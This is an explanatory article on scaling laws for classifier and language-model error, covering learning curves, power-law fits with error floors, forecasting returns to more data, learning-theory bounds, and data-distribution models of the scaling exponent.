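# Scaling laws for classifier error and forecasting the returns to more training data

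## Learning curves and the returns to more data

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or one of a thousand kinds of object for a photograph. Most classifiers learn from examples, and they usually make fewer mistakes when they have more of them. The improvement tends to follow a regular curve, and researchers call a formula for such a curve a scaling law. After training a classifier on ten thousand examples and then on a hundred thousand, a developer can extend the curve to estimate the error rate with ten million before paying to collect them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are also classifiers, and their developers use similar formulas to plan how much text to train on.

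### From a classifier to a learning curve

*Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem* (Banko and Brill, 2001) studies classifiers that a spelling checker could use to choose between commonly confused words, such as *its* and *it's*, *then* and *than*, or *weather* and *whether*. Each classifier looks at the few words on either side of a gap and picks the word that belongs there. No one has to label the training examples by hand, because well-edited text already contains the right word, which can be blanked out.

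A classifier learns from a training set of n examples, each labelled with its correct answer. It can do well on those examples by memorising them, so researchers measure its mistakes on a test set of examples left out of training. They use the result to estimate generalisation error, which is the expected share of wrong answers on new examples from the same source as the training data. If the classifier gets 80 of 1,000 test examples wrong, its estimated generalisation error is 8%. Test data can easily come from a different source. Banko and Brill, for example, trained on a mixture of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature but tested on the *Wall Street Journal*, so strictly they measured error on a related source.

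Most classifiers also give a probability for each class. Generalisation error ignores these probabilities, so a right answer at 51% counts the same as one at 99%. Cross-entropy loss takes them into account by averaging, over the test examples, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. In a worked example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a probability of 0.70 for the correct class gives a loss of −ln 0.70 = 0.36, and a probability of 0.30 gives a loss of 1.2. The loss is zero when the correct answer has a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity. A perplexity of 3 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely options.

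A language model does the same job as the *its*/*it's* spelling checker, but with many more classes. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, given the text so far. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this makes language modelling a form of classification, with the context as the input and each possible next word as a class. Researchers therefore apply the same theory to both, although it fits language less well because much of it assumes independent examples, and neighbouring tokens in a document are not independent. Language models also train on far more data. For them n counts tokens, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, put current training sets at trillions to tens of trillions of tokens. Researchers usually report loss for these models, because many continuations of a sentence are acceptable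 and counting exact matches ignores most of what the model has learned.

To see how error depends on data, one trains the same kind of classifier on 1,000 examples, then 2,000, then 4,000 and so on, and plots the test error against n. The result is a learning curve. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, give the exact definition, which for a classifier's error comes to

error(n) = E_S [ P( h_S(x) ≠ y ) ]

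Here S is a random training set of n examples, h_S is the classifier that the learning algorithm produces from it, and (x, y) is a new input with its correct class. The inner term is the generalisation error of one trained classifier. The outer average is over all possible training sets of size n, so the result does not depend on which one was drawn. Many papers on neural networks use "learning curve" for a plot of error against the number of steps in a single training run, which Viering and Loog call a training curve. A training curve is useful for judging whether a run has converged, but it does not directly show how a larger training set would change the error.

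### The three-parameter formula

A short formula fits many learning curves reasonably well:

error(n) = c + a·n^(−b)

The constant c is the error floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. The rest, a·n^(−b), is the reducible error, which more data can remove. The exponent b sets how fast the reducible error falls as n grows, and the coefficient a scales it by the same factor at every n. Cross-entropy loss often follows the same form, with its own values of a, b and c.

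Viering and Loog list fourteen formulas that researchers have fitted to learning curves and report that studies often find that this one fits well. They also describe sets of problems on which an exponential curve did better, and they conclude that no single formula suits every problem. This formula is therefore a well-supported default, but a forecaster still has to check it against the data in hand.

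Its main convenience shows on logarithmic axes. Subtract the floor from both sides and take logarithms:

log(error(n) − c) = log a − b·log n

This is the equation of a straight line with slope −b. Conversely, as Zhao and Ren (2026) note in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, if the reducible error has a constant slope on logarithmic axes over some range, it is a power law over that range.

The total error falls on a straight line only if the floor is zero. Take a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.05. At n = 100 the error is 0.15, at 10,000 it is 0.06, and at 1,000,000 it is 0.051. The reducible part drops tenfold at each step, but a straight line through the total error would give an exponent of about 0.2 from the first two points and about 0.035 from the last two, when the true value is 0.5. Real fits have the same problem. When *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted results from six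 language models, leaving out the floor changed the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two.

### What the exponent is worth

Doubling n multiplies the reducible error by 2^(−b). Halving the reducible error requires k times as much data, where k^(−b) = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/b). Neither result depends on a, c or the starting value of n.

| Exponent b | Reducible error left after doubling the data | Left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve it |
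|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 71% | 32% | 4 times |
| 0.35 | 78% | 45% | about 7 times |
| 0.1 | 93% | 79% | 1,024 times |
| 0.07 | 95% | 85% | about 20,000 times |

At the bottom of the table, small differences in b greatly change the amount of data needed, and many practical problems fall in this range. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) mostly measured exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. Each further halving of the reducible error multiplies the data needed by the same factor. At b = 0.1 that factor is 1,024, so removing three quarters of the reducible error takes about a million times the data.

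In absolute terms, the gains shrink faster than the percentages suggest. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, going from 100 to 200 examples lowers the error by 2.9 percentage points. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 lowers it by only 0.29 points, even though it adds a hundred times as many examples. The table also covers only the reducible error. If a classifier has an error rate of 5% and a floor of 4%, halving the reducible part lowers the total to 4.5%, which may be too small an improvement to matter.

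Lowering the coefficient a also reduces error. If a better model halves a and leaves b unchanged, then trained on the existing data it reaches the reducible error that the old model would reach with 2^(1/b) times as much. This is equivalent to a training set 4 times larger at b = 0.5 and 1,024 times larger at b = 0.1. So where the curve is shallow, even a modest improvement in the model can substitute for a great deal of data.

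### Three regions of a typical curve

A single power law describes only the middle of a full learning curve. Hestness and colleagues divide the curve into a small-data region, a power-law region and a region of irreducible error.

With very little data, a classifier does no better than guessing, and its learning curve is nearly flat. Hestness and colleagues saw this with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With fewer than about 25 images per class, their networks had an error near 99.9% and a loss of about 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) or more, about what picking a class at random would give. A forecaster who had only these points would conclude that more photographs were useless, although error starts to fall at about 25 per class. Hestness and colleagues also found that badly tuned networks could stay at the guessing level even with enough data to be in the power-law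 region.

In the power-law region, each new example still helps the classifier on unseen examples, and the reducible error falls along a straight line on log-log axes. Only in this region does the table's arithmetic hold and can b be read from the curve.

At the far end of the curve, the reducible error becomes small next to the floor, and the total error levels off. A forecast from the power-law region that leaves out the floor will overestimate the improvement here. Points measured only in the flat region locate the floor c fairly well but hold almost no information about b, so they are a poor guide to a different model or a cleaner data set with a lower floor.

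Part of the floor comes from the problem itself. After "so long and thanks for", the next word could be *all* or *everything*, and no amount of training text can determine which. Statisticians call the error of the best possible predictor the Bayes error, and for a language model the equivalent is the entropy of the text. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) defines the reducible loss as the loss above that entropy. In practice the floor is often higher, because wrong labels and the limits of the model add to it.

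Banko and Brill trained one of their classifiers on a billion words and sorted a sample of its remaining mistakes by hand. In 57% of them, the surrounding text contained an informative word that had never come up in training, as in "It's baseball's only team-owned spring training site". More data could fix those. In another 42%, the context was too ambiguous for a classifier that looks only at nearby words, and more data of the same kind would not help. In the last 1%, the newspaper itself had used the wrong word. So about 43% of the remaining error belonged to the floor, but most of that floor was specific to this classifier. One that took in the whole sentence or paragraph might well resolve some of the ambiguous cases.

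A learning curve can seem to level off well before more data stops helping. Banko and Brill first trained on up to one million words, roughly the upper limit of earlier work on the task, and plotted accuracy against the number of training words on a linear axis. The curve seemed to be levelling off, and they remarked that it might suggest only minor gains from more text. They then assembled a corpus of a billion words and ran five learning algorithms on it. Accuracy kept rising as far as they could measure, and the worst algorithm with about 20 million words beat the best one with a million. Any power law appears to level off on a linear axis, because each doubling of the data takes up twice the width of the one before. A logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same width, which makes the continuing gains visible.

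It is less clear how often real systems reach the true floor. Hestness and colleagues confirmed on toy problems that the floor exists, but they had not reached it in any of their real applications, so the last part of their sketch was an expectation there.

### The forecaster's question

Forecasting the returns to more data means extending a learning curve measured up to n examples to a training set k times as large, and judging how certain the forecast is. The extrapolation factor, k, is the training set size being forecast for divided by the largest size measured. Such forecasts are needed wherever examples are expensive. Medical researchers, for instance, extend curves from pilot data to decide how many patients they need for a model that predicts illness. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), a review of such methods, describes the accuracy of these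 extrapolations as variable.

If the formula holds all the way from n to k·n, the forecast is

error(k·n) = c + (error(n) − c)·k^(−b)

One can also solve for k, given a target error. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) does this for several tasks. For image classification, it starts from an error of 19.4% on 1.3 million images, sets a target of 5%, and uses an exponent of 0.309 with no error floor. The required k is (19.4/5)^(1/0.309), or about 81, which means roughly 100 million images.

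That answer depends heavily on the assumption that error has no floor. If c is 3% and the exponent stays the same, the factor becomes (16.4/2)^(1/0.309), about 900, and if c is 5%, no number of images is enough. Refitting the curve with a floor would also give a somewhat larger exponent, which would offset part of the increase, but the forecast would still depend on c, which the measured points may barely constrain.

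Uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further one extrapolates. Suppose the measurements place the exponent b between 0.28 and 0.34. Ten times the data would then leave between 46% and 52% of the present reducible error, a range narrow enough for most decisions. A thousand times the data would leave between 10% and 14%, so the pessimistic figure would be about 1.5 times the optimistic one. Zhao and Ren describe the general effect, in which the uncertainty widens with the logarithmic distance from the measured range. However, their calculation takes the power law and the floor as given, and an uncertainty band of this sort does not account for a curve that changes shape beyond the last measured point.

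## What learning theory predicts before any training

If theory supplied the exponent b in advance, a forecaster would have less to estimate from the measured points. Statistical learning theory relates a classifier's error to the number of examples and the variety of rules the classifier could have learned. It has provided values for b since the 1970s, the best known being 1 and 1/2. Both come from worst-case guarantees, which limits their use for forecasting.

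### The two classical rates

Learning theorists describe a learner by its class of rules, from which training picks one. A rule, such as "spam if the message has more than three links", assigns a fixed label to each input.

Take a class of M rules, one of which is perfect. The learner can then always find a rule that makes no mistakes on the training set, and the danger is that it picks a bad one that fits by luck. A rule with a true error above ε gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε. It gets all n right with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). With M rules, the chance that any bad one survives is at most M·e^(−εn). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives a result in MIT's *Learnability and VC Dimension*, a set of course notes:

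ε = ln(M/δ) / n

With probability 1 − δ, the error is at most ε, which falls as 1/n.

If no rule is perfect, a single mistake no longer rules anything out. The learner has to compare error rates measured on n examples, and such a rate typically misses the true one by an amount proportional to 1/√n, as an opinion poll does. The same counting argument then gives

ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

Here ε limits the gap between training error and true error for every rule in the class. The true error of the rule with the fewest training mistakes is therefore at most 2ε above that of the best rule in the class. The best rule's true error acts as the floor c, and the upper bound on the error above that floor falls as 1/√n.

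Most useful classes are infinite, such as the class of all straight lines in a plane, but Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a way to measure their size. A class shatters a set of points if its rules can produce every possible assignment of two labels to those points. The VC dimension, V, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in a plane can shatter some sets of three points but no set of four, so V = 3, and a linear classifier with d inputs has V = d + 1. Once n is well above V, the class can produce only about n^V of the 2^n possible labellings of n points. This count takes the place of M, and the guarantees become roughly V/n if the class contains a perfect rule and √(V/n) if it doesn't, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

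Such a guarantee can be informative for a very simple class of classifiers. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) treats a classifier that compares one number with a threshold, and bounds its error by ln(2/δ)/n. With 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, the bound is 0.37%. If the inputs are uniformly random and the learner puts its threshold halfway between the nearest examples of the two classes, the average error is about 1/(2n), or 0.05%. The bound is about seven times this average, but it has the right exponent, since both are proportional to 1/n.

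The same arithmetic gives a useless bound for a neural network. A network with a million 32-bit weights can represent at most 2^(32,000,000) rules, so ln M is about 22 million. With 1.3 million training images, the upper bound on its error is about 1,700%, even assuming that one of these rules is perfect. The image classifier in Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos's forecast had an error of 19.4% with that many images. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) describes standard VC bounds for deep networks as vacuous, the theorists' term for a bound above 100%.

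### Noise near the class boundary

Many problems fall between the 1/n and 1/√n cases, and where they fall depends on which inputs have noisy labels. Let η(x) be the probability that input x belongs to class 1. The best possible classifier chooses class 1 wherever η(x) is above 1/2, and the excess error of any other classifier is its error above that optimum. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, use a condition known as Tsybakov's margin condition:

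P( 0 < |η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t ) ≤ C·t^α  for every t > 0

The left side is the share of inputs whose label is within t of a coin flip, leaving out exact coin flips, on which no classifier can gain. With α = 0 the condition has no force. A larger α means fewer ambiguous inputs. For classes with a finite VC dimension, the guaranteed exponent comes to about

b = (1 + α) / (2 + α)

This is 1/2 at α = 0, 2/3 at α = 1 and 5/6 at α = 4, and it approaches 1 as α grows.

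A high error floor does not imply that error falls slowly toward it. Suppose labellers flip 10% of all labels at random on an otherwise clear-cut problem. Then η is 0.1 or 0.9 everywhere, so no input has a nearly even chance of either label, and the exponent is close to 1, even though the error measured on such labels can never fall below 10%. If spam instead shades gradually into legitimate advertising, so that η passes steadily through 1/2, α is about 1 and the exponent drops to 2/3.

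### When only smoothness is known

The VC rates require a class of limited size that contains a good rule. A forecaster who cannot be sure of having such a class might assume only that η is smooth, meaning that similar inputs have similar label probabilities. This setting, called nonparametric, leads to much smaller exponents.

A classifier can estimate η at a given input by averaging the labels of all training examples within a distance h. With n training examples in d dimensions, about n·h^d lie that close, so the average has a sampling error of about 1/√(n·h^d). The value of η also differs between the input and its neighbours, which adds an error of about h^β, where β measures the smoothness of η. At β = 1, η changes at most in proportion to distance. For β above 1, achieving an error of h^β requires a local polynomial instead of a plain average. A smaller h reduces the second error but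 increases the first. The two are about equal at h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), which gives an estimate of η accurate to within about δ = n^(−β/(2β+d)).

An estimate this close leads to the wrong class only where η is within δ of 1/2. By the margin condition, such inputs make up at most C·δ^α of the total, and a mistake on one of them costs at most 2δ in excess error. The excess error is therefore of order δ^(1+α), so that

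b = β(1 + α) / (2β + d)

This shortcut loses a logarithmic factor, which Audibert and Tsybakov's full proof avoids. They assume the margin condition with parameter α, smoothness β, and inputs that fill a bounded, reasonably regular region, where their density stays between two positive constants. They also prove that when αβ is at most d, no classifier can guarantee a faster rate over all sources that meet these conditions.

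With α = β = 1, the formula reduces to b = 2/(2 + d):

| Input dimensions d | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.8 times |
| 5 | 0.29 | 11 times |
| 20 | 0.09 | 2,048 times |
| 100 | 0.02 | about 2 × 10^15 times |

In 20 dimensions, the exponent falls below 0.1. Halving the width of a neighbourhood divides its volume by 2^20, so it takes about a million times as many examples to keep the same number of neighbours. If the density of inputs can approach zero, the exponent drops a little further, to 2/23 or 0.087. More smoothness raises the exponent, and with β = 10 it would return to 0.5. The result therefore depends on α and β, which a developer rarely knows.

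For raw photographs, the formula gives a value of b that is far too small. A colour image of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 input values, so b would be about 0.00002 and more data would barely reduce the error. Networks learn from photographs far faster than that, so classifying real images must be much easier than the hardest smooth problem with the same number of inputs. Researchers try to capture what makes it easier with models that assume a particular data distribution.

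### One fixed source of data

In all these guarantees, the worst source of data can differ for each training set size n. A developer draws more examples from one source, so the error curve can be very different from the one the guarantees give.

Suppose a class has two rules that disagree about a single input, such as a rare word that appears with probability p, and the learner picks the wrong rule if it never sees the word in training. Its expected error is then p·(1 − p)^n, the chance of meeting the word in use times the chance of having missed it in n training examples. With p fixed at 0.01, the error falls exponentially, from 0.37% at 100 examples to 0.00004% at 1,000. If p is instead chosen to maximize the error at each n, which makes it about 1/n, the error is again 0.37% at 100 examples but 0.037% at 1,000, so it falls as 1/n. Each individual data source has a fixed p and therefore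 an exponential curve, while the 1/n curve shows the highest error that any source gives at each n.

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, worked out which rates are possible when the source stays fixed. Their guarantee must hold for every source, but its constants may differ from one source to the next. For problems with two labels, and sources on which rules in the class come arbitrarily close to zero error, they proved that every class of at least three rules falls into exactly one of three cases:

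- The best achievable rate is exponential. Every finite class belongs here, and so do thresholds on the whole numbers.
- The best achievable rate is 1/n. Thresholds on the real line are an example, because another candidate always lies between any two.
- Learning can be arbitrarily slow. The error still tends to zero, but for any learner and any rate, however slow, some source keeps the error at or above that rate at infinitely many values of n. The class of all possible rules is an example.

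How fast a class of rules can be learned depends on a guessing game. An opponent names an input, the learner guesses its label, and the opponent declares the guess wrong, provided that some rule in the class still agrees with all the answers so far. If the opponent cannot continue forever, the class is learnable at an exponential rate. In a version that is harder for the opponent, it names one input in the first round, two in the second, three in the third and so on, and the learner wins by ruling out one pattern of labels for the inputs in any round. If the opponent can continue forever in the first game but not the second, the rate is 1/n. If it can continue forever in both, learning can be arbitrarily slow. The VC dimension does not determine which rate applies, since Bousquet and colleagues give a class with infinite VC dimension that is learnable at an exponential rate.

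Early experiments had found both of the faster rates. In *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, Cohn and Tesauro trained small networks with 50 inputs and no hidden layer on between 40 and 500 examples. One task was to decide whether more than half of 50 binary inputs were 1, and the other was to decide whether 50 real numbers between 0 and 1 added up to more than 25. The networks had the same number of weights for both tasks, and so the same VC dimension. Error fell exponentially on the binary task and roughly as 1/n on the real-valued one, and both curves lay below the theoretical bounds. The theorem may explain the difference, because binary inputs allow only finitely many rules, while real-valued inputs allow infinitely many.

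Researchers often measure exponents such as 0.1 or 0.3, which are not among the three cases but are consistent with them. In a class where learning can be arbitrarily slow, a particular source may well produce a power law with a small exponent. Even where the rate is exponential, the constants for a given source may delay the rapid fall in error until n is far larger than any budget allows. The theorem also concerns the best possible learner. Bousquet and colleagues show that a learner that simply chooses a rule that fits the training data can improve arbitrarily slowly on a class where a specially designed learner would achieve an exponential rate.

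The assumption of a near-perfect rule is also a serious restriction, especially for text, where the next word is often ambiguous. Hanneke and Moran (2026) removed it in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* and found that the excess error over the best rule in the class falls exponentially for finite classes. For infinite classes, the best guarantee is nearly exponential, somewhat faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slow, depending on the class. So 1/√n is not the typical curve even with noisy labels, because the excess error for each fixed data source eventually falls faster than that if the class allows any guaranteed rate.

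### Why an upper bound is not a forecast

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) quotes the VC bound for the case without a perfect rule and concludes that the learning curve is a power law with exponent 1/2. This conclusion does not follow, because the bound is only an upper limit on the curve, and the curve need not fall at the same rate as the bound.

The actual learning curve could be steeper than the bound, like the exponential curves in the rare-word example, but for a long time it could also be shallower. Suppose a network has V = 10 million, the bound is √(V/n), and the actual reducible error is n^(−0.3). The bound stays above 100% until n passes 10 million. It falls faster than the error but doesn't meet it until about 3 × 10^17 examples, thousands of times more than the tokens in today's largest training sets. Until then, a measured exponent of 0.3 is compatible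 with a theoretical rate of 1/2.

Bounds also do not reliably rank the options a developer has to choose between. Course notes from the University of British Columbia point out that an algorithm with a better proven bound may still be worse than another, because a tighter bound for the other may not have been proved yet. Some bounds even rise as the training set grows while the measured error falls, as Nagarajan and Kolter found for several bounds for deep networks (cited in Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020, *Generalization bounds for deep learning*).

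Theorists have since found non-vacuous bounds for large models, but these can still be far from the actual loss. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, the best bound for GPT-2 Small is 14.84 bits per token, while the measured loss was 7.37 and guessing at random among all tokens would give 15.62. Such a loose bound can show that the model learned something general, but it helps little in estimating what another billion tokens would add. *Seer* (2026), a work on fitting learning curves, likewise calls computational learning theory "of limited utility" for estimating how many more examples a classifier needs.

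### Bounds that do follow the curve

The best reply to this criticism is that a bound that uses the actual training data may follow the actual curve. Valle-Pérez and Louis tested such a bound from a family called PAC-Bayes ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). These bounds give each rule a prior weight, and the guarantee is better when rules with a high weight fit the data.

In Valle-Pérez and Louis's version, the prior weight of a rule is the chance that a network with random, untrained weights computes it. Let P(S) be the chance that such a network happens to label the whole training set S correctly. For a rule drawn at random, by prior weight, from those that fit the data, the bound is

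−ln(1 − error) < [ ln(1/P(S)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ] / (n − 1)

where δ and γ are small failure probabilities for the draw of the training set and of the rule. If ln(1/P(S)) is 1,000 for a set of 10,000 examples, and δ and γ are both 5%, the error is below 9.7%.

This bound can fall more slowly than 1/n because ln(1/P(S)) grows with the training set. Each new example multiplies P(S) by roughly the chance of predicting that example correctly, so ln(1/P(S)) rises by about the current error. If the error is a·n^(−b), with b between 0 and 1, these increases add up to about a·n^(1−b)/(1 − b). Dividing by n gives a bound of about error/(1 − b), which has the same exponent as the error. At b = 0.3, the bound would be about 1.43 times the error. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that the exponents match for large n under mild conditions, but the factor 1/(1 − b) requires a further assumption about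 how much the error varies between examples.

To test this, they trained 19 network architectures on five image datasets, including handwritten digits and small colour photographs, with the classes merged into two. They trained each network until it made no mistakes on its training set, repeated this at a range of training set sizes, and fitted straight lines on logarithmic axes to both the test error and the bound. The two sets of exponents correlated well, and both clustered by dataset and varied much less between architectures. The exception was simple fully connected networks, whose exponents were clearly different from the rest, and the bound reproduced that difference.

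The exponents from the bound matched the measured ones less well in absolute terms, probably because Valle-Pérez and Louis could only approximate P(S), using a theory of infinitely wide networks and a further numerical shortcut. Some of the measured curves for the colour photographs were also not clean power laws. Strictly, the guarantee applies only to a rule drawn at random from those that fit, and Valle-Pérez and Louis rely on experimental evidence that ordinary training behaves similarly.

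The main difficulty for a forecaster is that P(S) depends on the labels. Computing the bound for a training set ten times larger requires those examples and their labels, so the bound can save training runs but not the cost of collecting data. The computation also grows with the cube of n, which limits it to about 100,000 examples. To go beyond the data in hand, a forecaster would have to extrapolate the bound as they would a measured learning curve, and the proof that the bound's exponent is right assumes that the error follows a power law.

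## Exponents derived from simple models of the data

Worst-case guarantees cover every source of data, which makes them poor forecasts. Theorists can instead assume a kind of source simple enough to analyse, then calculate the learning curve it produces. This gives an exponent b for the curve itself, which depends on a property of the data that a forecaster might be able to measure, such as how unevenly the examples are spread over common and rare cases.

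### A learner that only memorises

The simplest of these models comes from *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021). The inputs are separate items, such as words, and each item always has the same label. The learner stores every labelled item in the training data. It repeats the stored label if an item comes up again, and any new item counts as an error.

Let p_k be the frequency of the k-th commonest item. Like the single rare word in the earlier example, this item contributes p_k·(1 − p_k)^n to the expected error. Adding up all the items gives

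error(n) = Σ p_k·(1 − p_k)^n

Each term falls exponentially, but the shape of the whole curve depends on how the frequencies vary.

Suppose first that there are m items, all equally common. Then p_k = 1/m, and

error(n) = (1 − 1/m)^n ≈ e^(−n/m)

With 1,000 items, the error is 37% after 1,000 examples, 0.7% after 5,000 and 0.0045% after 10,000. On logarithmic axes this curve keeps getting steeper, so no single exponent b describes it.

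In many real data sets, an item's frequency falls as a power of its rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Let p_k, the frequency of the k-th most common item, be proportional to k^(−(1+s)), with s above zero. Rare items make up a larger share of the data when s is smaller.

After n examples, the learner has probably seen the items with frequencies well above 1/n and missed those with frequencies well below it. The dividing line is at the rank K where p_K = 1/n, so K is proportional to n^(1/(1+s)). The error is roughly the total frequency of all items beyond K. Summing k^(−(1+s)) from K onward gives about K^(−s)/s, so the error is proportional to K^(−s), or n^(−s/(1+s)). Hence

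b = s / (1 + s)

Hutter replaces the sum with an integral, which gives the same exponent and also the coefficient a. If p_k is close to s·k^(−(1+s)), then a = s^(1/(1+s))·Γ(s/(1+s))/(1+s), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

| Tail exponent s | Exponent b | Error after 1,000 examples | After 1,000,000 | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 63% | 34% | 2,048 times |
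| 0.5 | 0.33 | 11% | 1.1% | 8 times |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.8% | 0.09% | 4 times |

Hutter compared fitted power laws with the exact sum for s = 0.1 and s = 1 and found that they matched almost perfectly except at very small n.

A sum of exponential curves can follow a power law because the items that contribute most to it change as the training set size n grows. At any n, most errors come from items with a frequency of about 1/n. More data removes those errors, and most of the remaining ones then come from still rarer items. If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, fewer rare items remain and the error falls as about 1/n. Hutter shows that the error cannot stay far below 1/n as long as there are infinitely many items. Power laws are therefore common in this model, but exponents well below 1 require a heavy tail of rare items.

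If the number of items is finite, the power law eventually ends. Hutter calculated the learning curve for a word-classification task, using word frequencies from a book in which more than half of the words appear only once. A power law fitted the curve reasonably well at moderate n, but at larger n the error fell faster than the fit, as the learner ran out of new words. Zipf's law for words cannot supply a useful exponent by itself, because word frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank, so s is about zero, where the formula no longer works.

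Noisy labels do not change the exponent. For squared loss, Hutter finds that noise adds an error floor and a term of order 1/n, which soon becomes small compared with n^(−b) because b is below 1.

Statisticians call the memoriser's error the missing mass, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) analyses it for a wider class of frequencies that includes exact power laws. The mathematics is therefore well founded, but it is less clear how well it applies to neural networks. A useful image classifier has to label photographs it has never seen, which a memoriser cannot do because it learns nothing about one item from a similar one. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning and does not know whether the formula for b holds outside this model.

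### From items to skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the items with "quanta", indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, such as a fact or the ability to continue a numerical sequence. This allows for generalisation, because one skill can help with many inputs.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that each prediction depends on at most one quantum, and that the k-th most useful quantum is relevant with a frequency p_k proportional to k^(−(1+s)). A network learns a quantum once the training set contains at least τ examples that use it. With n examples, about n·p_k of them use the k-th quantum, so the last one learned has rank K, where n·p_K = τ. K is therefore proportional to (n/τ)^(1/(1+s)). If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that need it, the reducible loss is proportional to the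 total frequency of the quanta not yet learned, which is proportional to K^(−s). The exponent b is therefore s/(1+s), as for the memoriser.

The threshold τ affects only the coefficient, multiplying it by τ^b. At b = 0.5, raising the threshold from one example to 100 makes the reducible loss ten times as high, but the loss still falls at the same rate.

The model also links the returns to data with the returns to model size. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the number of quanta a network can learn is proportional to its size N, and the reducible loss is proportional to N^(−s). An exponent of 0.5 for model size would imply an exponent of 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 for data. Researchers can check this relation without knowing what the quanta are. For training that uses each example only once, Michaud and colleagues assume that the number of steps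 needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k, which gives the same exponent as for data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that this exponent is usually too low for training steps.

In this model, a smooth learning curve is an average over many sudden improvements. Michaud and colleagues saw this in networks trained on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each task fairly abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

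The power law in the frequencies is assumed here, but it may have a deeper explanation. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from a model in which data points form clusters, and recovers b = s/(1+s) as a limiting case. *Effective Frontiers* starts from a similar assumption and describes learning as gradually covering a long tail of patterns.

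The claim that everything a network learns comes in discrete pieces, called quanta, is the weakest part of the quantization model. Michaud and colleagues found that a language model's loss on a single token usually drops at several model sizes instead of only one. They suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta, but acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also treat the quanta as independent, although some probably build on others.

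The model is also hard to use for forecasting because no one can count quanta the way they count words. Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate the frequencies of quanta by grouping similar predictions, but the uncertainty in the exponent s was at least 0.2. If s is really 0.1, an estimate of 0.3 would give b = 0.23 instead of 0.09. A forecaster would have to infer s from the learning curve, so the model would add little to an ordinary fit.

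### Examples on a surface of few dimensions

Photographs almost never repeat exactly, so a classifier has to classify a new one by similar examples. The geometric account relates the classifier's loss to the distance between examples. The smoothness formula from learning theory also uses distances, but its exponent for photographs is far too small because every input value counts as a dimension. Most combinations of those values look like random static rather than photographs. If photographs can vary in only d independent ways, they lie on a d-dimensional surface, called a manifold, and d is their intrinsic dimension.

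Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, used this idea to explain the returns to model size. A model that divides a d-dimensional unit cube into small cubes of side h, and gives a constant output in each, needs h^(−d) small cubes, so with N parameters h is about N^(−1/d). If the correct output changes at most in proportion to distance, the model is off by about h, and its squared error is about h², or N^(−2/d). If the model instead fits a linear function in each small cube and the correct output is smooth, the model is off by about h², and its squared error is about h⁴, or N^(−4/d).

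Many neural networks produce piecewise linear functions, so Sharma and Kaplan expect an exponent of about 4/d. Cross-entropy loss gives the same exponent, because it also grows with the square of the difference between the predicted and correct probabilities when the two are close.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) applies the argument to training set size. When n examples are spread over a d-dimensional surface, the distance from a new input to the nearest example is typically about n^(−1/d), so halving that distance takes 2^d times as many examples. If the model fits every training example exactly, its loss is zero at the nearest example, and its loss at the new input depends on how fast the loss grows between the two points.

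| Assumptions | Exponent b | Value for d = 20 | Data needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, the correct output and the loss change at most in proportion to distance | at least 1/d | at least 0.05 | at most about a million times |
| All three are also smooth | typically 2/d or more | 0.1 | 1,024 times |
| The model is also an accurate piecewise linear approximation | typically 4/d or more | 0.2 | 32 times |

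The first row is a theorem, while Bahri and colleagues support the other two with an informal argument about typical cases. All three assume noise-free data, a model with many more parameters than examples, and a loss that varies continuously with the model's output. Generalisation error does not vary continuously, because an answer switches from right to wrong as soon as another class becomes the most probable, so the constants 2 and 4 do not automatically apply to it.

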